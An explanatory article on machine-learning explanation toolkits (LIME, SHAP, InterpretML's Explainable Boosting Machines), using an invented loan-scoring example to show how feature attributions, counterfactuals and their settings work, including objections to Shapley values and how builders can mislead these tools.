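# Open-source explanation toolkits for machine-learning models and how far their outputs fit their users

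## The kinds of explanation a toolkit can produce

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those outcomes. After this training, the model can take a list of inputs describing a new case, called features, and return a prediction. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income and existing debt, and the prediction a score for how likely they are to repay.

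An explanation toolkit is a free software library that takes a trained model and returns output meant to show why the model makes its predictions. People want these libraries mostly because modern models are so large. A linear regression with a few features is easy to follow because it multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. But a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no human can trace them all. In *Managing explanations*, written for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

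In the European Union, the customer also has a legal claim to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes its judgment in a case where an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation good enough to understand the decision and challenge it.

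### An invented loan decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank's model scores applicants on two features, income and debt, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light debt | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average debt | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
| Heavy debt | 0.30 | **0.35** (the applicant) | 0.45 |

The applicant, who has a middle income and heavy debt, scores 0.35 and is refused. Two of the nine combinations have no score because the example does not need them.

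A bank could print a table this small, but real models have too many features for that. AI Explainability 360, the IBM toolkit that Arya, Bellamy and colleagues introduced in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), includes a credit demonstration with 23 features. With only three levels for each feature, the full table would have more than 94 billion cells.

An explanation method uses a few cells, which vary with the kind of explanation. A feature attribution that compares the applicant with a low-income, average-debt borrower uses four (0.40, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.35), while a plot of the applicant's score against income uses the bottom row. A counterfactual explanation needs only the applicant's cell (0.35) and one on the other side of the cut-off, such as 0.60.

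### What each kind of output contains

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its part in a prediction. For a loan application, it shows how far income and debt each pushed the score up or down. Many attribution methods need a reference input, which is the input or set of inputs that the software compares the case with. An applicant's middle income counts in their favour if the reference input is a low-income borrower, but against them if it is a high-income borrower. *Methods Overview* treats this as a useful property, since comparing a prediction with different groups lets people ask different questions. Because the result depends on the reference input, an attribution is hard to interpret without it.

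An *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) shows what the model would predict for one person if a single feature were different. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method. The software holds every other feature at that person's value, moves the chosen one through its range and plots the model's prediction at each step. For the applicant, the curve for income runs 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and never reaches the cut-off, so a raise alone would not have secured the loan. The curve for debt, from heavy to light, runs 0.35, 0.60, 0.65.

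A *partial dependence plot* is the average of many ICE curves, and it shows how the model responds to a feature across a whole population. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) has the relation in symbols. Write $g(x_S, x_{C_i})$ for the prediction when the feature of interest takes the value $x_S$ and all the others keep the values they have for person $i$. The ICE curve for person $i$ follows $g$ as $x_S$ changes, and with $n$ people the partial dependence curve is

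$$f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_S, x_{C_i}).$$

Goldstein and colleagues wanted individual curves because averages can mislead. In the loan table, raising income from low to middle moves a person with heavy debt from 0.30 to 0.35 and a person with average debt from 0.40 to 0.60. The average rises from 0.35 to 0.475, a gain that neither person gets, and it stays below the cut-off even though the second person is now above it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that parallel ICE curves mean the feature has the same effect on everyone, while curves that diverge or cross mean its effect depends on other features. The curves here diverge because extra income helps more when a person doesn't have heavy debt.

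A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that would receive a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. Their definition gives every explanation the same form: the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$; had they been $v_1', v_2', \ldots$, with everything else constant, it would have returned $p'$. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For the applicant, that means average debt instead of heavy debt, which gives a score of 0.60, enough for approval. High income with light debt would also bring approval, at 0.70, but requires two changes.

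How small a change is depends on the measure of distance, and Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not settle on one. They thought several varied counterfactuals would often serve a person better than the single closest, since people can change some facts about themselves and not others. They also made clear that a counterfactual describes only the model, not the world. For example, someone may trust a person for being a Capricorn and would stop if the birthday turned out to be wrong. That explains the trust without showing that astrology is true. Similarly, the applicant's counterfactual holds whether or not heavy debt makes people default.

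Some explanations contain no scores. A *prototype* is a real example that represents a dataset or resembles the case at hand, and it shows the reader how similar past cases turned out. It comes from the bank's records of earlier borrowers and uses none of the cells in the loan table. In the credit demonstration by Arya and colleagues, a loan officer sees that three earlier customers who resembled a new applicant all defaulted, and decides to hold off on the loan.

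A *rule* states conditions under which the model makes a particular prediction. In the example, "heavy debt means refusal" is true at every income level, so it accounts for the applicant's refusal. This rule and the ICE curve for income use the same three cells. The rule is easier to remember, but it doesn't show that a high earner with heavy debt came within 0.05 of approval. A set of rules can also describe a whole model or serve as the model itself.

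Two kinds of output get confused in that last case. A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a complex one, either everywhere or near one input. Suppose an analyst sums up the bank's model as "approve unless debt is heavy". This surrogate agrees with the bank's decisions in six of the seven cells, but it approves the low-income borrower with average debt, whom the bank refuses at 0.40. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) observe in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that simplification usually reduces faithfulness because it leaves out corner cases.

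If the bank replaces its model with the one-line rule, the rule becomes a *directly interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to read without a separate explanation method. It is perfectly faithful because there is no other model for it to misrepresent. However, the bank now lends to the borrower it used to refuse, which may or may not be a good decision. Short decision trees, sparse linear regressions and small rule lists are also directly interpretable. How small they must be is a matter of judgment, and Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. In a regression with hundreds of features, a person can still read any one coefficient but can hardly keep the whole model in mind.

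### How the kinds divide

Three distinctions recur in the literature, and Arya and colleagues built them into a decision tree for choosing a method. One is between *local* explanations, which concern a single prediction, and *global* explanations, which concern the behaviour of the whole model. Counterfactuals are local and partial dependence plots are global, but published lists sometimes classify other methods differently. *Methods Overview* classifies ICE as local, whereas Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, classify it as global. Both classifications are reasonable, because each curve describes one applicant but an ICE plot usually shows a curve for everybody in the dataset.

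A *post-hoc* explanation is one that a separate method computes after training, whereas a directly interpretable model is its own explanation. This distinction also blurs, because an interpretable model can yield a standard post-hoc attribution. In a linear regression, multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, the quantities that the attribution library SHAP estimates for models of any type.

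A *static* explanation does not change in response to the person who receives it, while an *interactive* one lets people dig further, or ask for another kind of explanation, until they are satisfied. If the bank's refusal letter says that average debt would have meant approval, the applicant may wonder whether a higher income would have worked instead. The answer is in the bottom row of the table, but the applicant cannot get it from the letter. AI Explainability 360 had no interactive method at its release, and its makers noted that few existed anywhere. Schwalbe and Finzel use "interactive" more broadly, to include systems in which people correct the model through its explanations, for instance by relabelling a case or giving a feature less weight.

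Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some only submit inputs and record the predictions. *Methods Overview* describes their common recipe as sampling some data, altering it, collecting the model's predictions for the altered data and aggregating the results. Everything done so far with the loan table works this way and requires no knowledge of how the bank's model arrives at 0.60. Other methods need the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, or the activity of individual parts of a neural network.

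Query-only methods work on any type of model, including one that a bank rents from a supplier and cannot inspect. Such arrangements are common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by British regulators in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. But queries can be slow or expensive, and a model's owner may limit them so that outsiders cannot search for inputs that game the score. Methods that use a model's internals avoid some of these problems, and they can show what a network represents between input and output, which queries cannot reveal directly. However, they work only on models with the right structure, and only for people to whom the owner gives access.

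### Who receives the explanation

Dhar and colleagues sort recipients by what they know and what they are trying to do. Developers know the technology well and lending less well. They want to find and fix the model's errors, so they can use nearly anything a toolkit produces, including the output of methods that inspect the model's internals. A loan officer knows lending well but little about machine learning, and wants to know whether to act on a particular recommendation. Regulators and auditors fall between these two groups in their knowledge of both subjects. They need global explanations because they ask whether the model as a whole complies with the law.

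These are roles, and one person can move between them. A developer who audits a model is doing a regulator's job, and a loan officer who has to defend a refusal to an applicant needs an explanation that suits the applicant.

The applicant usually knows the least about lending and models, and has the most to lose from the decision. Wachter and colleagues list three things such a person might want: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result next time. Counterfactuals suit the third best. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend them for lay people, and give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower.

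Feature attributions for customers are more contentious. Dhar and colleagues match attribution methods with developers and auditors, but not with applicants. International insurance supervisors evidently disagree, since in one of their sample explanations a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can see from these percentages which factors mattered, but not how much the premium would fall after a year without accidents.

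European law now leans towards explanations of that second sort, at least for credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union has said that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The applicant's ICE curve for debt contains that information, and the counterfactual contains it for a single change.

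## LIME and SHAP, which score each feature's part in a prediction

LIME and SHAP are probably the two best-known libraries for feature attribution. Both can work by only querying the model, and both return one number per feature. LIME gets its numbers by fitting a simple surrogate model near the case, while SHAP uses a formula for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. The methods are similar enough that, on the loan table, changing the weights turns one into the other.

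### How LIME explains a prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole can still be close to linear near a single case. The procedure has five steps.

1. LIME describes the case in yes-or-no terms that a person can follow, even if the model itself uses something more obscure. For a text, the terms are the words in it. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels. For a table, the package normally records whether each number falls in the same range as the case's own value.
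2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some terms switched off at random. That means deleting words, greying out patches or moving a number into another range.
3. It submits every copy to the model and records the prediction.
4. It weights the copies by how close they are to the original.
5. It selects a few of the terms and fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

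In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ the copy's yes-or-no description. LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the model's, and the weight $\pi_x$ makes errors near the case count most. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which keeps the list of features short. Finding the exact optimum under that rule is intractable, so they pick $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then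 fit the coefficients by least squares.

A small example using the loan table needs only four copies. In it, switching off income replaces the applicant's middle income with a low one, switching off debt replaces heavy debt with average debt, and each replacement halves a copy's weight.

| Copy | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Middle income, heavy debt (the applicant) | 0.35 | 1 |
| Low income, heavy debt | 0.30 | ½ |
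| Middle income, average debt | 0.60 | ½ |
| Low income, average debt | 0.40 | ¼ |

The best-fitting surrogate starts at 0.467, adds 0.10 if the copy keeps the applicant's income and subtracts 0.20 if it keeps the applicant's debt. LIME would report +0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt. The surrogate gives the applicant 0.367 instead of the true 0.35 because income adds less for someone with heavy debt, and fixed coefficients cannot reflect that.

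Ribeiro and colleagues' best demonstration uses a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned the quirks of one collection of messages, which its accuracy score did not reveal. A developer can act on that discovery even if the weight on "Posting" is inexact.

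They also described where the method fails. If a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", patches of the image can't explain the prediction, because the sepia covers the whole photograph. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will be faithful. Measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled copies is a partial safeguard. LIME's fitting routine returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the predictions that the surrogate accounts for. In the miniature loan example, $R^2$ is 0.91, which most people would accept, although the surrogate misses the interaction between income and debt.

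### What LIME's default settings do

The formula leaves a lot open, and someone who changes nothing accepts a series of decisions by LIME's developers.

The kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. For images it is 0.25 and for text 25. The table setting gives a wide neighbourhood. By the formula in the original paper, a copy that differs from the case in every yes-or-no term still gets a weight of about 0.17, however many features there are. The width controls how much distant copies affect the coefficients. In the loan miniature, if each replacement cut a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, income would get +0.064 and debt −0.236. With equal weights for all four copies, they would get +0.125 and −0.175. A narrow kernel is more local, but it leaves fewer copies with much influence, so chance affects the result more.

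No width is obviously correct. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, compares choosing one to choosing how finely to smooth a histogram. People can judge the result by eye when there is one variable, but not when there are dozens, and without prior information any definition of the neighbourhood is arbitrary.

By default, the LIME package cuts each numeric feature into quartiles, and the weight compares being in the case's quartile with being in any of the others, higher or lower. Suppose the three income levels in the loan table were the bins. Heavily indebted borrowers with low and high incomes score 0.30 and 0.45, an average of 0.375, while the applicant, with a middle income, scores 0.35. If low and high incomes were equally common, a middle income would count slightly against the applicant, even though scores in that row rise steadily with income. Switching binning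 off makes the weight a slope, which is easier to reason about but assumes that the effect is linear.

The package shows at most ten features. In the 23-feature credit demonstration from AI Explainability 360, at least thirteen would not appear. If two features are about equally important and only one place is left on the list, a second run may swap one for the other.

Runs of LIME differ because the copies are random. The default is 5,000 copies for a table or a text and 1,000 for an image, with no fixed random seed. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) point out in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* that several runs on the same input can produce different explanations.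 Setting a seed makes the output repeatable, but it shows only one of the possible explanations. Drawing more copies reduces the variation but requires more queries. In 2016 a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

With binning off, LIME by default draws the copies' numeric values from a bell curve centred on the average of the training data rather than on the case. An applicant with unusual finances may then have few close copies, and the surrogate will mostly describe more ordinary borrowers. The user can centre the sampling on the case, but has to know that the option exists.

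Geada and colleagues built a modified LIME for TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit for business decision systems, where there may be no training data to sample from. It makes altered copies of the case by drawing values around the original ones, with a spread of 1% of the original value, and discards any copy whose closeness to the case is below 0.8. Because the copies are so close to the case, the model may give them all the same decision, which leaves nothing to fit. When too few copies get a favourable decision, the software doubles their number and changes more features in each.

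They recommend LIME for customers, who need only a ranking of the features that mattered, and SHAP for auditors and developers, who want to know how much each one mattered. That recommendation is slightly odd given LIME's instability, because a developer can rerun LIME and see what changes, but a customer gets only one letter.

### Shapley values on the loan table

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide a payoff among the members of a team. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. Calculating it requires knowing what every smaller team would have earned. In an explanation, the features are the team members and the prediction is the payoff.

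Researchers had already applied this to models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Their contribution was to show that LIME and five other methods all produce the same type of explanation, a starting value plus one number per feature, and that within this type only the Shapley values have three properties:

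- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the features' numbers add up exactly to the prediction.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its number does not fall.

LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency, or both. The 0.367 in the small loan example violates local accuracy because the model's score was 0.35.

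With $M$ features in a set $F$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In the loan table, $v(S)$ is the score of a borrower who has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference borrower's values for the rest. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orderings, so each bracket has a weight of ½.

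Take a reference borrower with low income and average debt, who scores 0.40. If income changes first, the score goes from 0.40 to 0.60, and then heavy debt brings it down to 0.35. If debt changes first, the score falls to 0.30, and then middle income lifts it to 0.35. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.60-0.40) + \tfrac12(0.35-0.30) = +0.125,$$
$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(0.30-0.40) + \tfrac12(0.35-0.60) = -0.175.$$

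The two numbers add up to −0.05, the gap between the applicant's 0.35 and the reference borrower's 0.40.

Now take a reference borrower with high income and light debt, who scores 0.70:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.65-0.70) + \tfrac12(0.35-0.45) = -0.075,$$
$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(0.45-0.70) + \tfrac12(0.35-0.65) = -0.275.$$

The model and the applicant are the same as before and only the reference has changed, yet income has gone from helping to hurting.

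Neither result shows that a raise from middle to high income would lift the applicant's score from 0.35 to 0.45. The +0.125 comes from comparisons with a low income, so it has no bearing on a raise. The −0.075 averages the 0.10 gap between those two scores with the smaller gap between two borrowers who have light debt. An applicant who wants to know what a raise would do needs the ICE curve.

### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

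The formula runs over every subset of the features, and 23 features have more than eight million subsets. Much of the SHAP library consists of ways to avoid that calculation.

*Kernel SHAP* works on any model and is very nearly LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression on switched-on and switched-off features returns the Shapley values, provided that there is no complexity penalty and that a copy $z'$ which keeps $|z'|$ of the case's $M$ features gets the weight

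$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

With two features, each copy that keeps only one of them gets a weight of ½. The applicant and the reference borrower get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at those two points. Refitting the surrogate to the four copies from the LIME example with these weights gives +0.125 for income and −0.175 for debt, which are the Shapley values.

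LIME and Kernel SHAP weight the altered copies differently. LIME gives a copy steadily less weight the further it is from the case. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetrical, so a copy that changes 22 of 23 features counts as much as a copy that changes one, and far more than a copy that changes half of them. A Shapley value is therefore "local" in the sense that it concerns one prediction, but its calculation uses copies all the way from the case to the reference. Kernel SHAP also samples subsets of features when there are too many to try, so it has some of LIME's randomness.

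Switching off a feature requires deciding what to put in its place. In principle, SHAP uses the model's average output given the values of the features that are still on, which would require knowing how the features depend on one another. Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and replaces the switched-off ones with values from a background dataset, regardless of the other features' values.

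*Tree SHAP* is a faster method for models made of decision trees, which are common in credit scoring. It gives exact values without sampling subsets. It can handle missing features in two ways. The "interventional" version fills them in from background data, as Kernel SHAP does. SHAP's developers suggest using 100 to 1,000 random rows of this data, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The "path-dependent" version needs no background data. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it.

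The path-dependent and interventional versions can disagree. Suppose the bank's model is a tree that splits on income first, and that 60% of the middle-income borrowers in the training data had heavy debt and the rest had average debt. If debt is missing, the path-dependent version gives the applicant 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.45. If 20% of the background data have heavy debt, the interventional version gives 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.55. The two versions therefore give income different SHAP values.

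Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the default has been "auto", which uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. This is convenient, but leaving out that one argument changes what the values measure, so two colleagues can get different values from the same model if only one of them supplies background data.

### How the SHAP package fits together

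Most SHAP users start with the `Explainer` object. They give it a model and some background data, and it picks an algorithm to suit the model. The options include Tree SHAP for tree-based models, a shortcut for linear models, and general methods that work through orderings of the features. Users can override the choice by naming another algorithm. SHAP also has explainers for neural networks, one of which builds on integrated gradients, a method that uses the network's internals.

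A *masker* determines how SHAP hides a feature. Background data are the usual masker for tables. SHAP's *API Reference* also lists maskers that blur or paint over parts of an image, hide pieces of a text, or estimate a missing value from the remaining features. This last method avoids the independence assumption. A *link function* sets the units of the explanation, for instance by converting probabilities to log-odds.

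SHAP returns an `Explanation` object, which holds the feature values, the attributions and the starting value in matching arrays, and all its plots use this object. A waterfall plot shows one prediction as a series of steps from the starting value to the final score, and a force plot puts the same steps on a single line. For a whole dataset, a beeswarm plot shows one dot per case for each feature, and a scatter plot shows a feature's attributions against its values. The standard bar plot averages the absolute attributions, so it shows how much income matters across applicants but not whether it raises or lowers their scores.

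SHAP is still under active development, and its *Release notes* (2026) record two recent changes that affect how to interpret its scores. Version 0.48.0, from June 2025, added a `CoalitionExplainer`, which lets users arrange features in groups, and support for Winter values, a version of Shapley values for nested groups. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a message for cases where the software uses only a sample of the background data, which serve as the reference for each explanation. Someone who supplies 50,000 borrowers may be getting a comparison with a small subset. But the message is at the "info" level, which Python normally hides, so many affected users will never see it.

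Changes since then have had more to do with speed and compatibility. The release candidate for SHAP 0.53.0 removed a dependency on the compiler Numba and extended Tree SHAP on graphics processors. SHAP reached version 0.54.1 in October 2026.

### What a user can change

The applicant's attribution can look very different depending on the settings. Every row below describes the same model and the same refusal.

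| Setting | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: low income, average debt (0.40) | +0.125 | −0.175 |
| Reference: high income, light debt (0.70) | −0.075 | −0.275 |
| Both of these borrowers as background data (average 0.55) | +0.025 | −0.225 |
| Reference: middle income, average debt (0.60) | 0 | −0.25 |
| First reference, in log-odds | +0.52 | −0.73 |
| First reference, with debt entered as two linked features | +0.10 | −0.15 in total |

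*The reference* has the largest effect. The third row is closest to normal practice, since most people use a whole dataset as background. Averaging almost cancels out income there, although income matters when the reference is either borrower alone. In the fourth row, the reference is the applicant's counterfactual, the nearest borrower whom the bank would approve. Debt accounts for the whole shortfall of −0.25, which the applicant would make up exactly by moving to average debt. This row is the most useful of the six for someone who wants to know what to change. TrustyAI includes a version of SHAP that generates background data from counterfactuals, and Geada and colleagues present it as one of their main additions.

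*The units* are easy to get wrong. For some popular tree models, including classifiers from the XGBoost library, the default is log-odds, defined for a probability $p$ as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In these units the applicant's debt gets −0.73. A reader could mistake that for a fall of 73 percentage points, but the score is only five points below the reference. SHAP's developers warn that the total will not match the model's predicted probability unless the user converts it to a probability.

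*The grouping of features* matters when two features carry the same information. Suppose the bank also records monthly repayments, which track debt perfectly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) analysed this case in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, for methods that account for the link between features. Adding a third player changes the orderings. On the loan table, income drops from +0.125 to +0.10, and debt and repayments get −0.075 each, although the model's scores for real borrowers have not changed. If the user groups debt and repayments, the group first competes with income as a single player and then divides its share, which restores income to +0.125. The coalition features that arrived in 2025 serve this purpose.

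*The plot* changes only the presentation.

The user cannot change the form of the answer, which is a starting value and a list of numbers that add up to the prediction. As a partial exception, for tree models SHAP can also return interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effect with each other feature. With the first reference, income gets +0.20, debt gets −0.10, and the combination of the two gets −0.15. This explains the refusal more informatively, because it shows that heavy debt takes away most of the benefit of a better income. shapiq, a separate library, also calculates interactions among larger sets of features. Explanations that include interactions can be long, since 23 features have 253 interactions even when only pairs are counted.

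### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance. They accept the theorem behind these values but dispute whether its conditions describe what people want from an explanation.

Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to handle missing features. A method can account for the links between features ("conditional") or ignore them ("interventional"), and each approach has drawbacks. Suppose a bank's model never uses postcode, but postcode predicts income. A conditional method can give postcode a share of the score, although changing the postcode wouldn't change the prediction. Some researchers see this as useful because it can reveal a feature that is standing in for a protected characteristic. Others find it absurd to credit a feature that the model ignores. Conditional methods also need a good model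 of how the features are related, which can be harder to build than the explanation.

Interventional methods avoid this problem but query the model on inputs that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature's value breaks that rule and creates an input unlike anything in the training data. The model's output for that input is close to arbitrary, yet it is used to calculate the explanation.

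SHAP's developers defend the interventional choice in the Tree SHAP documentation by citing Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), who treat feature relevance as a causal problem. On this view, an explanation should show how the model's output responds when someone changes its inputs, regardless of how the features are related in the world. That seems right for a developer checking what the code does, but it is less help to a regulator who suspects that the model uses a proxy for race. It also leaves the problem of impossible inputs unsolved.

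If a sensitive feature has a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can also reach different figures, depending on whether the auditor counts the copy. Grouping the features helps, as does a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. But both require outside knowledge about the features, and Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

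Another objection concerns the additive form of the scores. If a model multiplies together independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, for example, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. The equal split is defensible, since removing either feature would make the product zero. But a reader who expects larger scores to mean larger effects can't tell from these scores which input to adjust.

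The most important objection for the applicant is that a Shapley value does not show whether to raise or lower a feature. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of zero and a variance of one across the population. A person at $x = 1$ scores 2, the highest possible score, and has a Shapley value of +2. Moving to $x = 2$ would halve the score, even though the positive Shapley value and above-average $x$ suggest that a higher $x$ would be better.

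Choosing a better reference answers part of this. Merrick and Taly (2019) propose using the values to explain why a case received its score rather than the score of a particular reference case, as the loan example does. This is clearer than a comparison with the average prediction, which may not be anyone's score (no borrower in the loan table scores 0.55). Kumar and colleagues reply that even with a desirable reference, each value is still an average over many partial changes and need not match the effect of any one of them. The fourth row of the settings table avoids this problem only because the applicant and the reference differ in one feature.

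The numbers still correctly divide the gap between two scores according to a fixed rule, and the rule is defensible if the reader wants such a division. Kumar and colleagues argue that readers rarely do, and they are surely right about an applicant who wants the loan next year. Their case is weaker for a developer, who may only want to notice that a meaningless word has a high weight. However, they cite research in which data scientists trusted SHAP's output without understanding what it represented.

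### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

A dishonest model-builder can also exploit the impossible inputs. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unfamiliar inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. Slack and colleagues aimed the same attack at LIME, which also depends on altered copies.

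A bank, for example, could hide its lending system's use of ethnicity from an auditor. The system would score applications that look real partly on the applicant's ethnicity, and those that look artificial on income and debt alone. Kernel SHAP queries the system mostly with artificial applications, so it would attribute the scores mainly to income and debt, even though ethnicity affects real customers' scores.

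The attack has to be deliberate, so it gives developers no reason to distrust explanations of their own models. It matters to regulators and others who must rely on what a company says about itself, and they are also the most likely to have only query access to the model.

One response is to make the altered inputs more realistic. Aas and colleagues (2019) and Frye and colleagues (2019) developed methods that sample hidden features consistent with the visible ones, which leaves such a system with less to detect. Like all conditional methods, these require the auditor to have a good model of what real applications look like, and a builder with better data may still be able to tell altered inputs from real ones. TrustyAI's narrow sampling might also help, because copies within about 1% of a real case are harder to spot, though its makers designed it for stability and not as a defence.

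An auditor can also compare decisions on real applications without using the toolkit, by matching applicants who have similar income and debt but differ in ethnicity. The hidden rule has to apply to those applications because they are the ones the builder wants to affect.

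## InterpretML and models built to be read directly

LIME and SHAP explain models that have already been trained. InterpretML, a Python library from Microsoft, runs post-hoc methods like these on models of any kind, but it also trains models that can be interpreted directly without them, which its documentation calls "glassbox" models. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) gave both parts of the library the same commands and charts so that developers could compare methods side by side.

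For post-hoc explanation, InterpretML offers LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots and Morris sensitivity analysis, which ranks features by changing them one at a time. Its LIME and SHAP explainers build on the original packages, so those packages' settings still matter. Its glassbox models include linear models, decision trees, a piecewise linear regression and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. Most of the library's release notes are about the EBM.

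### The form of an Explainable Boosting Machine

An EBM is a generalized additive model, a type that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented in the 1980s. A linear regression gives each feature a fixed slope, whereas a generalized additive model gives each feature a curve of any shape. To make a prediction, the model finds the height of each curve at the person's value and adds up the heights. EBMs also include terms for selected pairs of features:

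$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower repays, and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature. $P$ is the list of selected pairs of features, and each $f_{ij}$ is a table of values for one pair, which the software draws as a heat map.

The link function $g$ converts the prediction into units that can be added together. For yes-or-no outcomes these are log-odds, because a sum of probabilities can exceed 1. In an example from InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, two features that each contributed 0.6 would give an impossible total of 1.2. A model of house prices needs no conversion, so its curves are in dollars.

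The loan table shows why the pair terms matter. Moving from low to middle income adds 0.20 to the score at average debt but only 0.05 at heavy debt. In a sum of separate curves, that step must be the same size at every level of debt, so the curves can't fit both. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help, because the two steps are still unequal, at 0.81 and 0.23.

Suppose these four borrowers are equally common and the model works directly in scores. The starting value is their average, 0.4125, and the best fit looks like this:

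| Borrower | Income curve | Debt curve | Total from curves | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle income, average debt | +0.0625 | +0.0875 | 0.5625 | +0.0375 | 0.60 |
| Low income, average debt | −0.0625 | +0.0875 | 0.4375 | −0.0375 | 0.40 |
| Middle income, heavy debt (the applicant) | +0.0625 | −0.0875 | 0.3875 | −0.0375 | 0.35 |
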